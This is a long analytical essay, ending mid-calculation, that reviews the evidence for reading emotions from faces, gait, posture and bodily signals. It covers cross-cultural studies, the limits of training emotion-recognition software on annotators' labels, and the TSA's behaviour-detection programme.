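Most affect recognition systems learn from observers, as OpenFace 3.0 did from the annotators who labelled its training pictures. Training teaches a network of this kind to predict the annotators' word, so at its very best it answers as they would. Someone who buys the software wants to know how likely a person is to be angry, given the face. The network estimates how likely an annotator is to say "angry". The two quantities are connected like this:

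p(angry | face) = p(angry | face, annotator says "angry") × p(annotator says "angry" | face) + p(angry | face, annotator says something else) × p(annotator says something else | face)

Training emotion-recognition software on more labelled pictures improves its estimate of what annotators will say about a face. No number of labels can by itself show how often a person is angry when annotators say so. Perception studies, in which psychologists ask people what they see in a face, therefore measure the same kind of judgment that the software learns to predict.

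Supporters of universal expressions reason that if people everywhere recognise an expression, people everywhere must also produce it, and that it must then be innate. Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, disputes this reasoning. The premise that people everywhere recognise the same expressions rests largely on Ekman's work in New Guinea.

### The Fore and the three photographs

In the late 1960s Ekman and the psychologist Carroll Izard independently showed photographs of posed faces to people in several literate countries, and both found high agreement on which emotion word fitted which face. Ekman (1993) recalls that Tomkins had advised them both and told neither about the other. But people in Japan and Brazil could have learned from films and magazines what an angry American looks like. Ekman therefore went to the Fore, in the highlands of New Guinea. In an interview published by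 Macmillan, he describes people who had never seen a photograph, a magazine or a mirror.

The first results, which Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen published in 1969, were mixed. Observers chose an emotion word from a short list for each photograph. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reports that Americans chose the expected word from 69 percent of the time, for anger, to 97 percent, for happiness. Among Fore participants who answered in Pidgin, 99 percent chose the expected word for happiness, but only 38 percent did for surprise and 29 percent for disgust. Of those who answered in the Fore language, 56 percent called the sad face angry. Ekman and colleagues acknowledged that agreement was higher in the literate groups, but still concluded that all cultures share the link between facial movements and emotions.

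In their better-known 1971 study, Ekman and Friesen replaced the word list with stories. Each participant heard a story and pointed to the photograph that fitted it. In the sadness story, someone's child had died. In the fear story, a person sat alone in a house with no knife, axe or bow while a wild pig stood in the doorway. The 189 adults chose from three photographs and the 130 children from two. Between 86 and 100 percent of adults picked the smile for the happiness story, depending on the other two faces, and 82 to 87 percent picked the scowl for the anger story.

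How well adults recognized fear depended heavily on which other faces they were shown. Between 64 and 87 percent picked the frightened face when the others were angry, disgusted, sad or happy. When one of the others was surprised, between 28 and 52 percent did, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

The children's scores ran from 76 to 100 percent, which the textbook counts in favour of an evolved ability because they look better than the adults' scores. With two photographs, however, half of all guesses are right. If a share *k* of participants know the answer and the rest guess among *n* photographs, then

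observed rate = k + (1 − k) / n

For the sadness story, 77 percent of adults chose correctly when the alternatives were disgust and surprise, and 76 percent of children did when the only alternative was surprise. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 66 percent of the adults and 52 percent of the children knew it.

Some doubts concern the fieldwork. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues recount in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* that Richard Sorenson, a member of the expedition, later described the trouble with relying on interpreters, who could lead participants in conversation towards the answer they thought the visitors expected. Sorenson also published figures for a group of Fore that nearly match those of 1969, but he wrote that people had named the faces in their own words, whereas the 1969 article describes them choosing from a list. Gendron,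 Hoemann and colleagues (2020) point out the overlap in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* and add that Ekman denied having used free naming, which would mean that the samples were different. Fifty years on, it is hard to tell which task produced which numbers.

### What a short list of answers does

James Russell collected the objections in a 1994 review, *Is There Universal Recognition of Emotion From Facial Expression?* The most important concerned forced choice, in which participants must pick from the researcher's list. An observer who thinks a scowling man is concentrating may answer "angry" because it is the nearest option. Barrett notes that the usual list also leaves out "groaning at a bad pun" and "gastric discomfort".

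Participants can also work by elimination. Someone who has already used "happy" and "sad" on earlier faces may give a puzzling face the remaining word. This produces agreement even on faces that mean nothing to the participant.

Observers can also use valence and arousal to narrow the choices. Suppose an observer can tell only that a gasping face is unpleasant and highly activated. Of the six usual words, that rules out "happy", "sad" and "surprised" and leaves "afraid", "angry" and "disgusted". Guessing among these three gives the expected answer, "afraid", 33 percent of the time, but a researcher who counts all six words sets chance at 17 percent. With 100 observers, the difference is more than four standard errors, so the researcher would report highly significant recognition of fear even though the observers had recognised no particular emotion.

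In an experiment published in 1993, Russell varied the list of words observers could choose from to label a scowling face. Depending on the list, they agreed on contempt, disgust or frustration, so agreement alone could not establish that "anger" was the right answer.

Ekman replied in 1994 that Russell had misread the evidence. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) treat the matter as closed, because people gave comparable answers when they matched faces to stories and when they used their own words. The story results are weak evidence, since participants still chose among two or three faces, and a story about a man ready to fight describes what his face and body are about to do. Free naming is a better test, and according to Ekman, Izard found that people still agreed on most emotions when they used it. Ekman and Keltner, replying to a newspaper article by Barrett, also cite a study by Jonathan Haidt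 and Keltner in which people in rural India and the United States described faces in their own words and gave similar answers. They count nearly 200 replications of the agreement found with word lists.

Those replications mostly share the design that Russell criticised. In the main meta-analysis of the field, from 2002, 95 percent of the studies asked participants to choose from a set of options, according to Barrett. Western participants chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for people in cultures less similar to the United States. The method can create agreement where none could have existed beforehand. Gendron and colleagues cite experiments in which it made invented emotion categories and contrived vocal sounds look universal.

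### Himba, Hadza and Trobriand observers

Nobody published a study of this kind in a small-scale society between 1975 and 2008. Gendron et al. (2018) sorted the old and new studies by how much help the task gave participants. Support for universal recognition was moderate to strong when researchers supplied the words or stories, and considerably weaker when participants answered freely.

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) directly tested the effect of supplying emotion words. The participants were 54 Himba, herders in remote villages of north-western Namibia, and visitors to a science museum in Boston. They sorted 36 photographs into piles by the feeling they saw in each face. The photographs showed six African American posers, each making a happy, sad, angry, frightened, disgusted and neutral face. Half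 of the participants heard six emotion words before the task and at intervals during it, and the other half heard none.

When they sorted faces without hearing emotion words, the Himba put smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but mixed up the scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. The Americans' piles were closer to the expected pattern, though only those who heard the words separated the sad faces from the disgusted ones. Asked what was in their piles, the Himba mostly named actions, such as laughing or looking at something. Hearing the words brought the Himba's piles only slightly closer to the expected pattern. On the study's measure of consistency, across both groups, participants who heard the words averaged 59 percent and those who did not averaged 54, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The difference between cultures was larger, with the Americans averaging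 67 percent and the Himba 50.

The Hadza of northern Tanzania are particularly relevant to the evolutionary claim because they still hunt and gather much of their food on a savannah like the one where early humans lived. Gendron and colleagues asked 43 Hadza and 45 Americans to say in their own words what they saw in six posed faces. Even without a list of emotions to choose from, the Americans gave the expected emotion or a synonym 73 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the Hadza. About half of the Hadza's answers referred to actions, compared with 6 percent of the Americans' answers.

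Crivelli and colleagues used a task as simple as Ekman's. They showed six photographs of faces, one of them neutral, to 68 children and adolescents on the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, and asked each to touch the face of the person who felt a particular emotion. Each participant heard only one emotion word, which ruled out answering by elimination. Two of the researchers had learned the language and lived in the communities, so they needed no interpreter. Spanish schoolchildren took the same test. The table gives the percentage of expected answers in the two studies.

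| Observers and task | Smile (happy) | Pout (sad) | Scowl (angry) | Gasp (afraid) | Wrinkled nose (disgusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish children, touch a face | 100 | 98 | 91 | 93 | 83 |
| Trobriand children, touch a face | 58 | 46 | 7 | 31 | 25 |
| US adults, own words | 78 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| Hadza adults, own words | 44 | 12 | 67 | 7 | 0 |

Trobriand and Hadza observers differed from the Western pattern on different faces. Hadza observers matched the scowl to anger more reliably than they matched any other face to its expected emotion, while for Trobrianders the scowl had the lowest match rate. The Hadza result is partly due to how freely they used their word for anger. They also applied it to the pout, the gasp and the wrinkled nose, and the scowl accounted for fewer than half of its roughly 60 uses. A word that people apply to most unpleasant faces will often match the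 label the researcher expected.

Participants did best with the smile overall, but it was also the only clearly pleasant face. Crivelli and colleagues found that two dimensions, corresponding closely to valence and arousal, accounted for nearly all of the structure in the Trobrianders' choices. Gendron and colleagues tested the same idea in a second task, in which Hadza participants heard a short story and chose between two faces. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, 43 of 48 participants chose correctly more than half the time. When the two faces were alike in both valence and arousal, as a scowl and a gasp are, 28 did. Nearly as many would have done so by guessing, although the group's average was still above chance.

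This agreement on valence is the best-supported cross-cultural result in the newer work, and it extends beyond posed photographs. *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (Gendron et al., 2017) reports that Trobriand adolescents who looked at Ekman's pictures of Fore people in daily life largely agreed with Americans about how pleasant and activated each person was, but not about which emotion words applied. Observers' judgments would therefore better support software that reported only valence than software that names emotions.

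### The gasping face as a threat

Trobriand observers often matched the wide-eyed, open-mouthed face that Western textbooks call fear with anger or threat. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed six photographs to 72 Trobriand adolescents. Half of them matched faces to emotions, and 56 percent of that group chose the gasping face for anger, while 6 percent chose the scowl. The other half matched faces to social motives, and 69 percent chose the gasping face for threat. The gasping face was also the most common choice for fear, at 39 percent, so the group associated it with both emotions.

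To avoid translating emotion words, the researchers then told a story and asked which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Of 58 Trobrianders, 78 percent chose the gasping face. Spaniards of the same age most often chose the scowl, though only 47 percent did. Crivelli and colleagues note that anthropologists have recorded similar faces as threats in other small-scale societies, and that Maori men make one, with the tongue out, in ceremonial dances. A security system that classified this face as fear could misread a threat, and one adjusted to classify it as a threat could treat a frightened person as hostile.

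Suttie (2017) reports that the psychologist Disa Sauter doubts how consistent these findings are. Her doubts have some basis. Trobriand children chose the gasping face about equally often for anger, fear and disgust, around 30 percent of the time for each, a much weaker link to anger than the adolescents showed. The samples were small, all the posers were Westerners, and adults might answer differently. The attack story supports the threat reading better than the word tasks do, because it gave the same result on two distant islands.

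Jessica Tracy, who also argues for universality in Suttie's article, studied the question in Burkina Faso with Richard Robins. According to Crivelli and colleagues' summary, they found the expected match 47.5 percent of the time, ranging from 84 percent for happiness to 33 for anger and 30 for fear. The overall rate is well above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing, but well short of the 70 percent that counts as strong evidence on Haidt and Keltner's scale. Most emotion researchers nonetheless accepted universal signals when Ekman surveyed them in 2014. Ekman and Keltner had suggested that Barrett's contrary findings came from using faces outside the set that Darwin and Tomkins had selected. That objection does not apply to the Hadza study by Gendron and colleagues, which used posed versions of the expressions that the theory proposes.

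### Same emotion, different faces, and the story behind them

Even Western observers rarely judge a face in isolation. Barrett uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open. Her eyes are squeezed shut and her mouth is wide open, and when people see only her face, she seems to be screaming in terror. The rest of the photograph changes what they see in it. The body also affects how people read a face, so a wrinkled nose looks like disgust unless the person also has clenched fists.

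*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) examines both the faces people make to portray an emotion and what others see in those faces. Earlier researchers had usually given untrained people a minimal prompt, which encourages stereotyped expressions. Le Mau's team used 604 photographs from two books by photographer Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed situations to play. In one, a biker leaves a bar as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

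The researchers had 839 people read the situations without the pictures and rate how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. The highest rating decided the category, which gave 128 scenes of anger, 94 of fear and only 2 of awe. Three experts coded the actors' faces with FACS by hand, because they had found that software systematically miscoded some movements. To compare any two faces, the team used a match score:

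match = 2 × number of shared action units / total number of action units in both faces

Two faces with five movements each, two of them in common, score 0.4. An identical pair scores 1.

If the actors had used one typical face for each emotion, the expected configuration should have appeared in more than 70 percent of that emotion's scenes and rarely in others. None of the 13 emotions met that standard. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity. The results for fear were stronger here than in the production studies, as they also were when students posed it.

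The team also used an algorithm to group the scenes by their emotion ratings, which produced 80 groups, and looked for groups whose faces were alike. The typical match score was at least 0.4 in 34 groups, of which one resembled the textbook face for fear and another was a blend of fear and surprise. This is good evidence against the textbook faces but weak evidence for any alternative set, because ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, and small groups can look consistent by chance.

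In the perception half of the study, 842 people rated the faces alone and another 845 rated each face together with its situation. Ratings of a face with its situation followed other people's ratings of the situation alone more closely than they followed ratings of the face alone. The written scenes may have had an unfair advantage, because Schatz wrote them to convey a definite predicament, whereas a photograph catches one instant. The actors were also performing for a photographer who may have preferred striking pictures to typical ones. Still, webcam software has even less information than the people who saw only the photographs, who could at least imagine a situation.

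### Six million videos

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries, with far more faces than any of these experiments. The researchers used judgments by English-speaking raters in India to train a neural network to score 16 kinds of facial expression, including awe, concentration, contentment, doubt, pain and triumph. Other software identified the subject of each video, such as a wedding, a fireworks display or a sports match. The researchers then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each of 12 world regions.

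The patterns were similar across regions. Faces that the network scored as awe were associated with fireworks, and those it scored as triumph with sporting events. Cowen and colleagues estimated that the regions shared 70 percent of the pattern. The software that sorted videos by topic might have been influenced by the faces, so the researchers repeated the analysis with topics drawn from the text accompanying the videos and got similar results.

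The design avoids several faults of the older work, because the people in the videos were not told a story, given a list to choose from or asked to pose for a psychologist. The result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that facial movements vary arbitrarily from culture to culture, and basic emotion theorists can reasonably claim it as a success.

But the 70 percent measures how similar the regions are, and the link between a face and its context could be equally weak in all of them, as with spontaneous smiles. The "awe" face could be missing from nearly all fireworks videos in every region, and the regions would still match. The finding is also compatible with the theory of constructed emotion. Gendron and colleagues had predicted some agreement between cultures wherever people do similar things in similar situations. People who upload videos hold weddings and play football in much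 the same way worldwide, and the Hadza and the Himba are poorly represented on video-sharing sites.

The network's labels are a further limit, because a high score for awe means only that raters would have called the face awe. The association with fireworks shows that such faces occur where one might expect awe, but the people watching did not report what they felt. Someone at the display might be bored, cold or frightened by the noise, and the network would give the same face the same score. If the researchers had trained the network on the word "gaping", they could have found the same association. Only separate evidence of what the people in the videos felt could show that "awe" is the better word.

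Keltner and his collaborators argue, partly from such results, that there are many more emotional expressions than the original six. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *What the Face Displays*, had 1,794 people judge 1,500 photographs of faces and bodies, and concluded that observers can distinguish at least 28 emotions. They also found that these categories blend into one another, which fits badly with products that return a single word. Le Mau and colleagues studied 13 emotions, including newer candidates such as awe, interest and pride, and did not find a dependable facial expression for these newer ones, although they had too few scenes of awe for a fair test.

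A weakness of the 2021 study was that all its raters came from one country. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. Several of them worked for Hume AI, which Cowen founded and which sells software for measuring expression. They asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to imitate faces in photographs and to rate, in their own languages, how far each face conveyed 48 emotions and mental states. They then trained a network to predict the ratings from the imitations, and identified 28 dimensions of facial expression, 21 of them with strong evidence of a shared meaning across the six countries.

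A list of 48 terms constrains people much less than a list of six, and the network worked from the imitators' faces, so it could not use the background of the original photograph. Both changes answer complaints that critics had made for decades. The remaining seven dimensions varied between countries to different degrees, so a product trained in one of the six countries would misread some faces in the others, even if it were judged only against what local observers see. However, the participants copied photographs and rated what the faces conveyed, so people in all six countries could agree about a scowl without anyone having been angry.

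## Studies of posture, gait and gesture

Engineers build software to read emotion from the body in places where a camera has no clear view of the face, such as a street or a station. In *Single-Stream Multi-Feature Fusion with Temporal Robustness for Gait Emotion Recognition*, Lyu, Quan and colleagues (2026) argue that at a distance a person's walk is a more reliable signal than the face, because walking is natural and unconscious. To support that claim, researchers need to compare how people move with what they feel, just as claims about faces require comparing expressions with feelings.

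### From joints to moods

*Identifying Emotions from Walking Using Affective and Deep Features* (Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) describes one such system. It reduces each frame of a video of someone walking to the estimated three-dimensional positions of 16 joints. From a single stride it calculates 29 measures of posture and movement. The posture measures include the volume of a box drawn around the body, the tilt of the head and the length of the stride, and the movement measures include the speed and jerkiness of the hands, feet and head. A neural network extracts further features, and a classifier uses both sets to label the person happy, angry, sad or neutral.

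The training labels came from 688 people recruited online, who each watched ten videos and rated how happy, angry, sad or neutral the walk looked. The raters saw motion-capture recordings as moving skeletons. For walks the researchers had filmed, they saw the original video where it was available, with the face hidden. The researchers labelled a walk "angry" if its average anger score passed 3.5 out of 5. They discarded walks that passed this threshold for more than one emotion, which removed some of the most ambiguous cases. Some of the walkers were actors, but Randhavane and colleagues labelled their walks by the raters' impressions too, ignoring the emotions the actors had meant to portray.

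Randhavane and colleagues relied on observers' judgments because someone watching through a camera cannot ask strangers how they feel, and people cannot always put their feelings into words. The system's accuracy of 80 percent is therefore a rate of agreement with onlookers. The researchers also chose many of the 29 quantities because earlier research had linked them to how observers judge a walk, so observers' judgments influenced both what the system measures and how it is scored.

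Newer systems score higher on the same kind of test. Lyu and colleagues call E-Gait the only popular public dataset in the field. It has 2,177 recordings of real people, each given one of the same four labels by experts. Of these, 1,835 come from a general collection of people walking, jogging and running. In the other 342, people thought about the different emotions as they walked. The best programs now match the experts' labels about 90 percent of the time, while a program that always gave the most common label would match 53 percent. However, experts labeling a jogger's mood may have little evidence beyond the jogging itself.

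Actors can make agreement higher still. In *The language of gait* (Putzolu, Sarasso and colleagues, 2025), an actress walked on a treadmill in eight moods, following the patterns that earlier studies had described for each. With her face blurred, more than 90 percent of 110 observers recognised at least one version of the happy, sad, frightened, angry and neutral walks. Only 38 and 45 percent recognised the two disgusted walks, which many took for fear or anxiety. The less intense of the two happy walks looked neutral to a third of the observers. Putzolu and colleagues designed the walks as clear examples for research on neurological patients. The result shows that observers share the research literature's idea of a sad walk, but not that sad people walk that way.

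### Winners, losers and borrowed bodies

Observers' impressions can still be right, and in some situations they are much more accurate when based on the body than on the face. The best-known evidence is *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012), which used photographs of people at moments of extreme feeling, including tennis players who had just won or lost a point. In one of four experiments described in Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), three groups of 15 people saw only the face, only the body, or both. Those who saw only the face did no better than chance at telling good moments from bad ones. Those who saw the body were far more accurate, whether or not they also saw the face.

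The observers did not realise this. Of those who saw face and body together, 53 percent said they had relied on the face. The researchers described the photographs to another group without showing them, and 80 percent of that group expected to judge by the face alone, while none expected to judge by the body alone.

In the other experiments the researchers combined faces and bodies from opposite situations. Viewers usually took a winner's face on a loser's body for a loser's. When viewers saw the faces alone, they rated those from good moments as more negative than those from bad ones. The researchers also attached bodies to the faces of volunteers who had imitated the winning and losing faces, and viewers again tended to judge the faces by the bodies.

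This also matters for face-reading software. Annotators who see a whole photograph may infer a mood from the body and believe they saw it in the face. A network that receives only the cropped face would then have to learn a label based on information missing from its input.

The experiments support a narrower claim than "posture reveals emotion". Observers had to separate good from bad, at peaks of intensity that are rare in an office or a shop. The researchers scored answers against the event itself, such as winning the point, without needing to know what each player felt. Viewers can tell from a clenched fist who won a rally partly because tennis players often celebrate that way. Someone who has just received good news by email may not move at all.

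### Poses recognised in Nicaragua

Western observers might agree about postures, as about faces, because they have seen the same films and pictures. Witkower, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Face Value*, therefore tested 113 adults from a Mayangna community in a forest reserve in Nicaragua. Most had never seen an American film or used the internet, and on average they could name fewer than one of 13 world-famous people. Each participant saw four photographs of an actor posing anger, sadness, fear and a neutral stance, with the face blurred, and pointed to the one that matched a given word.

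| Word given | Chose the expected pose | Share who knew it, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | 86% | 81% |
| Angry | 73% | 64% |
| Afraid | 47% | 29% |

Guessing would have given 25 percent. The results for anger and sadness are much stronger than those for posed faces in a similar task on the Trobriand Islands, where 7 percent of children picked the scowl for anger. Participants can't have relied on valence alone, because all three emotions are unpleasant. They probably didn't choose by elimination either, since 82 percent chose the same photograph for more than one word. The result for fear was much weaker. When asked for the frightened person, 40 percent pointed to the sad one, and among the 30 most isolated participants, 43 percent chose each of the two poses.

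Witkower and colleagues left out happiness, partly because observers recognise pleasant emotions from the body much less well. They also describe an earlier study in which 16 Kreung villagers in Cambodia watched moving points of light that traced a body's movements. The villagers recognised anger, but did not do significantly better than guessing for fear and sadness. These displays are similar to the input a gait classifier receives. Witkower and colleagues note that a fist and an open, protective palm look the same in such a display, and they would also look the same in a skeleton with one point for each hand.

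The Mayangna results are good evidence that some poses are widely understood, but they do not show that people adopt those poses when they feel the emotion. Most viewers will understand that an actor holding up his fists is angry, but few people who are angry with a colleague raise their fists at work. A pose may even be easy to recognise because it is exaggerated. The standard sad pose includes a lowered head, yet most of the judo winners whom Crivelli and colleagues filmed in Spain also lowered their heads.

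### Walkers who rated their own feelings

A few recent studies have asked walkers to rate their own emotions. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Emotion Detection from Floor Vibrations Induced by Footsteps*, put sensors on a wooden platform at Stanford University and had 30 people walk back and forth on it. Each person took nine walks of two to three minutes, eight of them with music and coloured lights chosen to change their mood, and rated their valence and arousal from 1 to 9 after each walk. The researchers analysed 20 of the 30, excluding people who had kicked the sensors, left early, misunderstood the scale or said that the music and lights had hardly affected them.

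For a person whose data it had never received, the system's estimates were off by an average of 1.54 points for both valence and arousal. How good that is depends on how much the ratings varied. Always guessing 5 would be off by an average of 2.2 points if the ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 9, but by only 1.2 if they were spread evenly from 3 to 7. The baseline that Wu and colleagues report is a simpler version of their own system, so it does not show how the system compares with always guessing 5.

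After training on about ten minutes of a person's own walking, the system's error fell to 1.11 for valence and 1.07 for arousal. Its estimates then correlated with people's ratings at .61 and .70, higher than most studies of spontaneous faces have found. Some of that correlation may come from the study's design. The music played while people walked, and people tend to fall into step with music, so the system may have picked up the beat. Wu and colleagues kept each ten-second crossing of the platform entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, but crossings from the same walk, with the same music and the same rating, could still appear in both.

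Shoes may also have affected the system's accuracy. In training, the system gives more weight to people whose walk resembles that of the person it is judging. This lowered the error for most participants, but not for one in hard-heeled boots or for the only one in high heels. Wu and colleagues suspect that nobody else in the training data walked like these two. The system did best with someone whose mood hardly changed during the session. It was off by only about 0.5 points for the people with weak reactions, whom Wu and colleagues had excluded from training because a network can learn to recognise a person's footsteps and repeat that person's usual rating, which would give a low error without detecting any change in mood.

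In a larger study with weaker results, *BODYinTRANSIT-Lab*, Dehshibi, Martínez Cortés and colleagues (2026) recorded 101 people walking while equipment altered the sound of their footsteps, which can make people feel lighter or heavier and change their mood. A network used their body movements to classify how pleasant each person felt, relative to that person's other walks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for each class, was only 45.9 percent, even though its training data came from the same sessions as the test data. Dehshibi and colleagues offer this as a first benchmark, and a better network may improve on it.

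*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tests how well a model that processes images and text can describe the emotions of people working with a robot, using their faces, their body language and the scene. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the model's descriptions scored 0.860 against those of human observers and 0.693 against what people said they had felt. The two scores come from separate studies, and participants reported their feelings only after the robot had handed over the object, so faulty memory may explain part of the gap. Still, one would expect such a gap if the model had learned to judge as an onlooker does.

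### Behavior detection at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used human observers to make this kind of inference. Its program, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), began as a test in 2003 and expanded to 42 airports in fiscal year 2007. By 2012 it had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. It had cost about $900 million by then, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

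Officers worked in pairs and watched passengers in the security line, usually for less than 30 seconds each. They looked for signs of stress, fear or deception and added up points for each sign. Their training covered 94 indicators. Barrett and colleagues report that TSA agents learned to detect emotions from the standard facial configurations. A passenger who scored too many points went through a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if the passenger scored still more points or if they discovered something such as a forged document.

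The reasoning went from behaviour to an inner state, then from that state to a plan to do harm. Both steps were reverse inferences. Even an officer who correctly recognised fear could not tell from it whether a passenger had a bomb or was afraid of flying.

GAO found that the available evidence did not support the method. It examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies. In these studies, people judging from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of the analyses found no difference in accuracy between trained professionals such as police officers and untrained people. The cues researchers had studied most, including fidgeting, shifts of posture and avoiding eye contact, were only weakly linked to lying. In experiments, liars move their hands and feet less, though many people believe they move them more.

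The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent agency, disagreed with GAO. It had paid for a validation study, published in 2011, in which SPOT found substantially more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did. GAO objected that the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random, and that TSA had collected the data unevenly across airports and months. The study counted passengers as "high-risk" if they had a forged document or a prohibited item, or were arrested. Catching people with forged papers may be useful, but it does not show that SPOT can detect terrorists or read emotions.

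Officers also differed in how they applied the indicators. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 called some of the indicators subjective, and officers' referral rates varied significantly between airports. GAO cites a small 2010 study of a similar program in another country, which initially found that officials questioned a larger share of the passengers picked for their behaviour than of those picked at random. The difference vanished when the researchers compared passengers with similar physical attributes. They concluded that it had been "more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

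SPOT tested cues and human judgment, so its failure does not prove that software would fail. GAO described automated methods that combine body movement, voice and brief facial movements as more promising, though at an early stage. A camera can measure fidgeting more consistently than a tired officer, but that does not make fidgeting a better sign of lying. A program that combines many weak cues still needs training examples from passengers whose feelings or intentions are known.

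Congress withheld $25 million from TSA in 2015 until the agency produced evidence for its behavioral indicators. TSA cut the list from 94 to 36 and submitted 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 175 of them provided no valid evidence for the indicators they were cited for. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. The other three supported eight indicators, which left 28 with no valid evidence.

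According to GAO, TSA ended the separate program in fiscal year 2017 and began moving the program's officers into ordinary screening work. TSA kept the method, however, and HSToday reports that it began training screeners on the 36 revised indicators in August 2017. GAO later found that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its baggage screening and explosives-detection dogs, but none for behavior detection.

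## Laboratory and daily-life studies of heart rate, skin and other bodily signals

Heart rate and sweating can change for many reasons besides emotion. Many people still regard such signals as a more objective guide to emotion than faces or gestures, which are easier to control, because few can slow their pulse or stop their palms from sweating at will. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, describe a growing call among mental health researchers to supplement or replace self-reports with sensors.

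### What drives each signal

The autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart and the sweat glands, has two main branches. The sympathetic branch generally releases energy for action, and the parasympathetic branch restores it. Sympathetic activity speeds the heart and parasympathetic activity slows it, so a faster pulse can result from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity, or both.

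Suppose the woman at her desk wears a smartwatch, and at three o'clock her heart rate rises from 68 to 92 beats a minute. She may have come back up the stairs with a cup of coffee, since exercise and caffeine can both speed the heart. Her manager may have asked to see her straight away, or a friend may have written to say she has had her baby. The watch displays 92 in all of these cases. A motion sensor could help rule out the stairs, though the heart takes a while to slow down after a climb. It could not distinguish the manager's request from the friend's news.

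Heart rate variability is the small variation in the time between heartbeats. The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, and parasympathetic activity causes most of this rhythm. Low variability therefore suggests that the body is prepared for effort, but age, posture and the pace of breathing also affect variability.

Researchers measure skin conductance by passing a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers or palm. Sweat conducts electricity, so the current flows more easily as the sweat ducts fill. Researchers record the slowly changing level or count the brief jumps in it, called skin conductance responses. Only the sympathetic branch controls these sweat glands, so conductance is easier to interpret than heart rate, but a sudden noise or a deep breath also produces a jump.

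A belt around the chest records how fast and how deeply someone breathes. Breathing is partly voluntary, and talking changes it regardless of what the speaker feels. Skin temperature, usually measured at the finger, falls when sympathetic nerves narrow the small blood vessels there. It also falls when the room is cold.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the electrical activity of large groups of brain cells through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits this activity into frequency bands, from delta (1 to 4 cycles a second) up to gamma (above 30). In *Investigating Patterns for Self-Induced Emotion Recognition from EEG Signals*, six emotions looked much alike in the three slowest bands and differed clearly only in the gamma band, including at electrodes near the temples. Jaw and scalp muscles produce electrical activity in the same range, and one of the main chewing muscles lies under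 the temples. Some of the difference between joy and sadness could have come from smiling or clenching the teeth.

### Two hundred experiments on emotional "fingerprints"

A combination of bodily signals may identify an emotion even when each signal alone is ambiguous. For example, fear might raise the pulse, cool the fingers and quicken the breath in a pattern that no other emotion produces. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, call this the fingerprint hypothesis and trace it to basic emotion theory, among other theories. Under this hypothesis, episodes of anger could vary a little and still share a pattern that distinguishes them from fear.

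The rival hypothesis comes from the theory of constructed emotion, which holds that the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do. An angry driver who shouts needs more oxygen than an angry employee who says nothing, so their hearts should behave differently. On this view, bodily changes should vary widely within each emotion and overlap between emotions.

Siegel and colleagues compared the two hypotheses by combining 202 laboratory studies of about 8,400 healthy adults, published between 1950 and 2013. In each study, researchers had tried to evoke an emotion, for instance with a film or by harassing people during a task, and had measured at least one autonomic signal at rest and during the emotion. Siegel and colleagues expressed each change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings spread:

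d = (average during the emotion − average at rest) / standard deviation

If resting heart rates in a sample have a standard deviation of 10 beats a minute, a *d* of 0.5 is a rise of five beats a minute. The table gives the average changes for three of the signals that researchers measured most often. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Signal | Anger | Fear | Happiness | Sadness | Disgust | Neutral |
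|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.07* | 0.21* |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.37* | 0.45 | too few studies | 0.32 |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.15* |

Happiness and sadness are nearly identical in this table, although people usually call them opposites. Blood pressure rose even in the "neutral" condition, which the researchers intended to evoke no emotion.

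A short calculation shows how little these differences would help someone trying to identify an emotion. Suppose that readings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both of two equally common emotions. The best possible guess between them from one reading is then right this often:

share correct = Φ(difference between the two values of d / 2)

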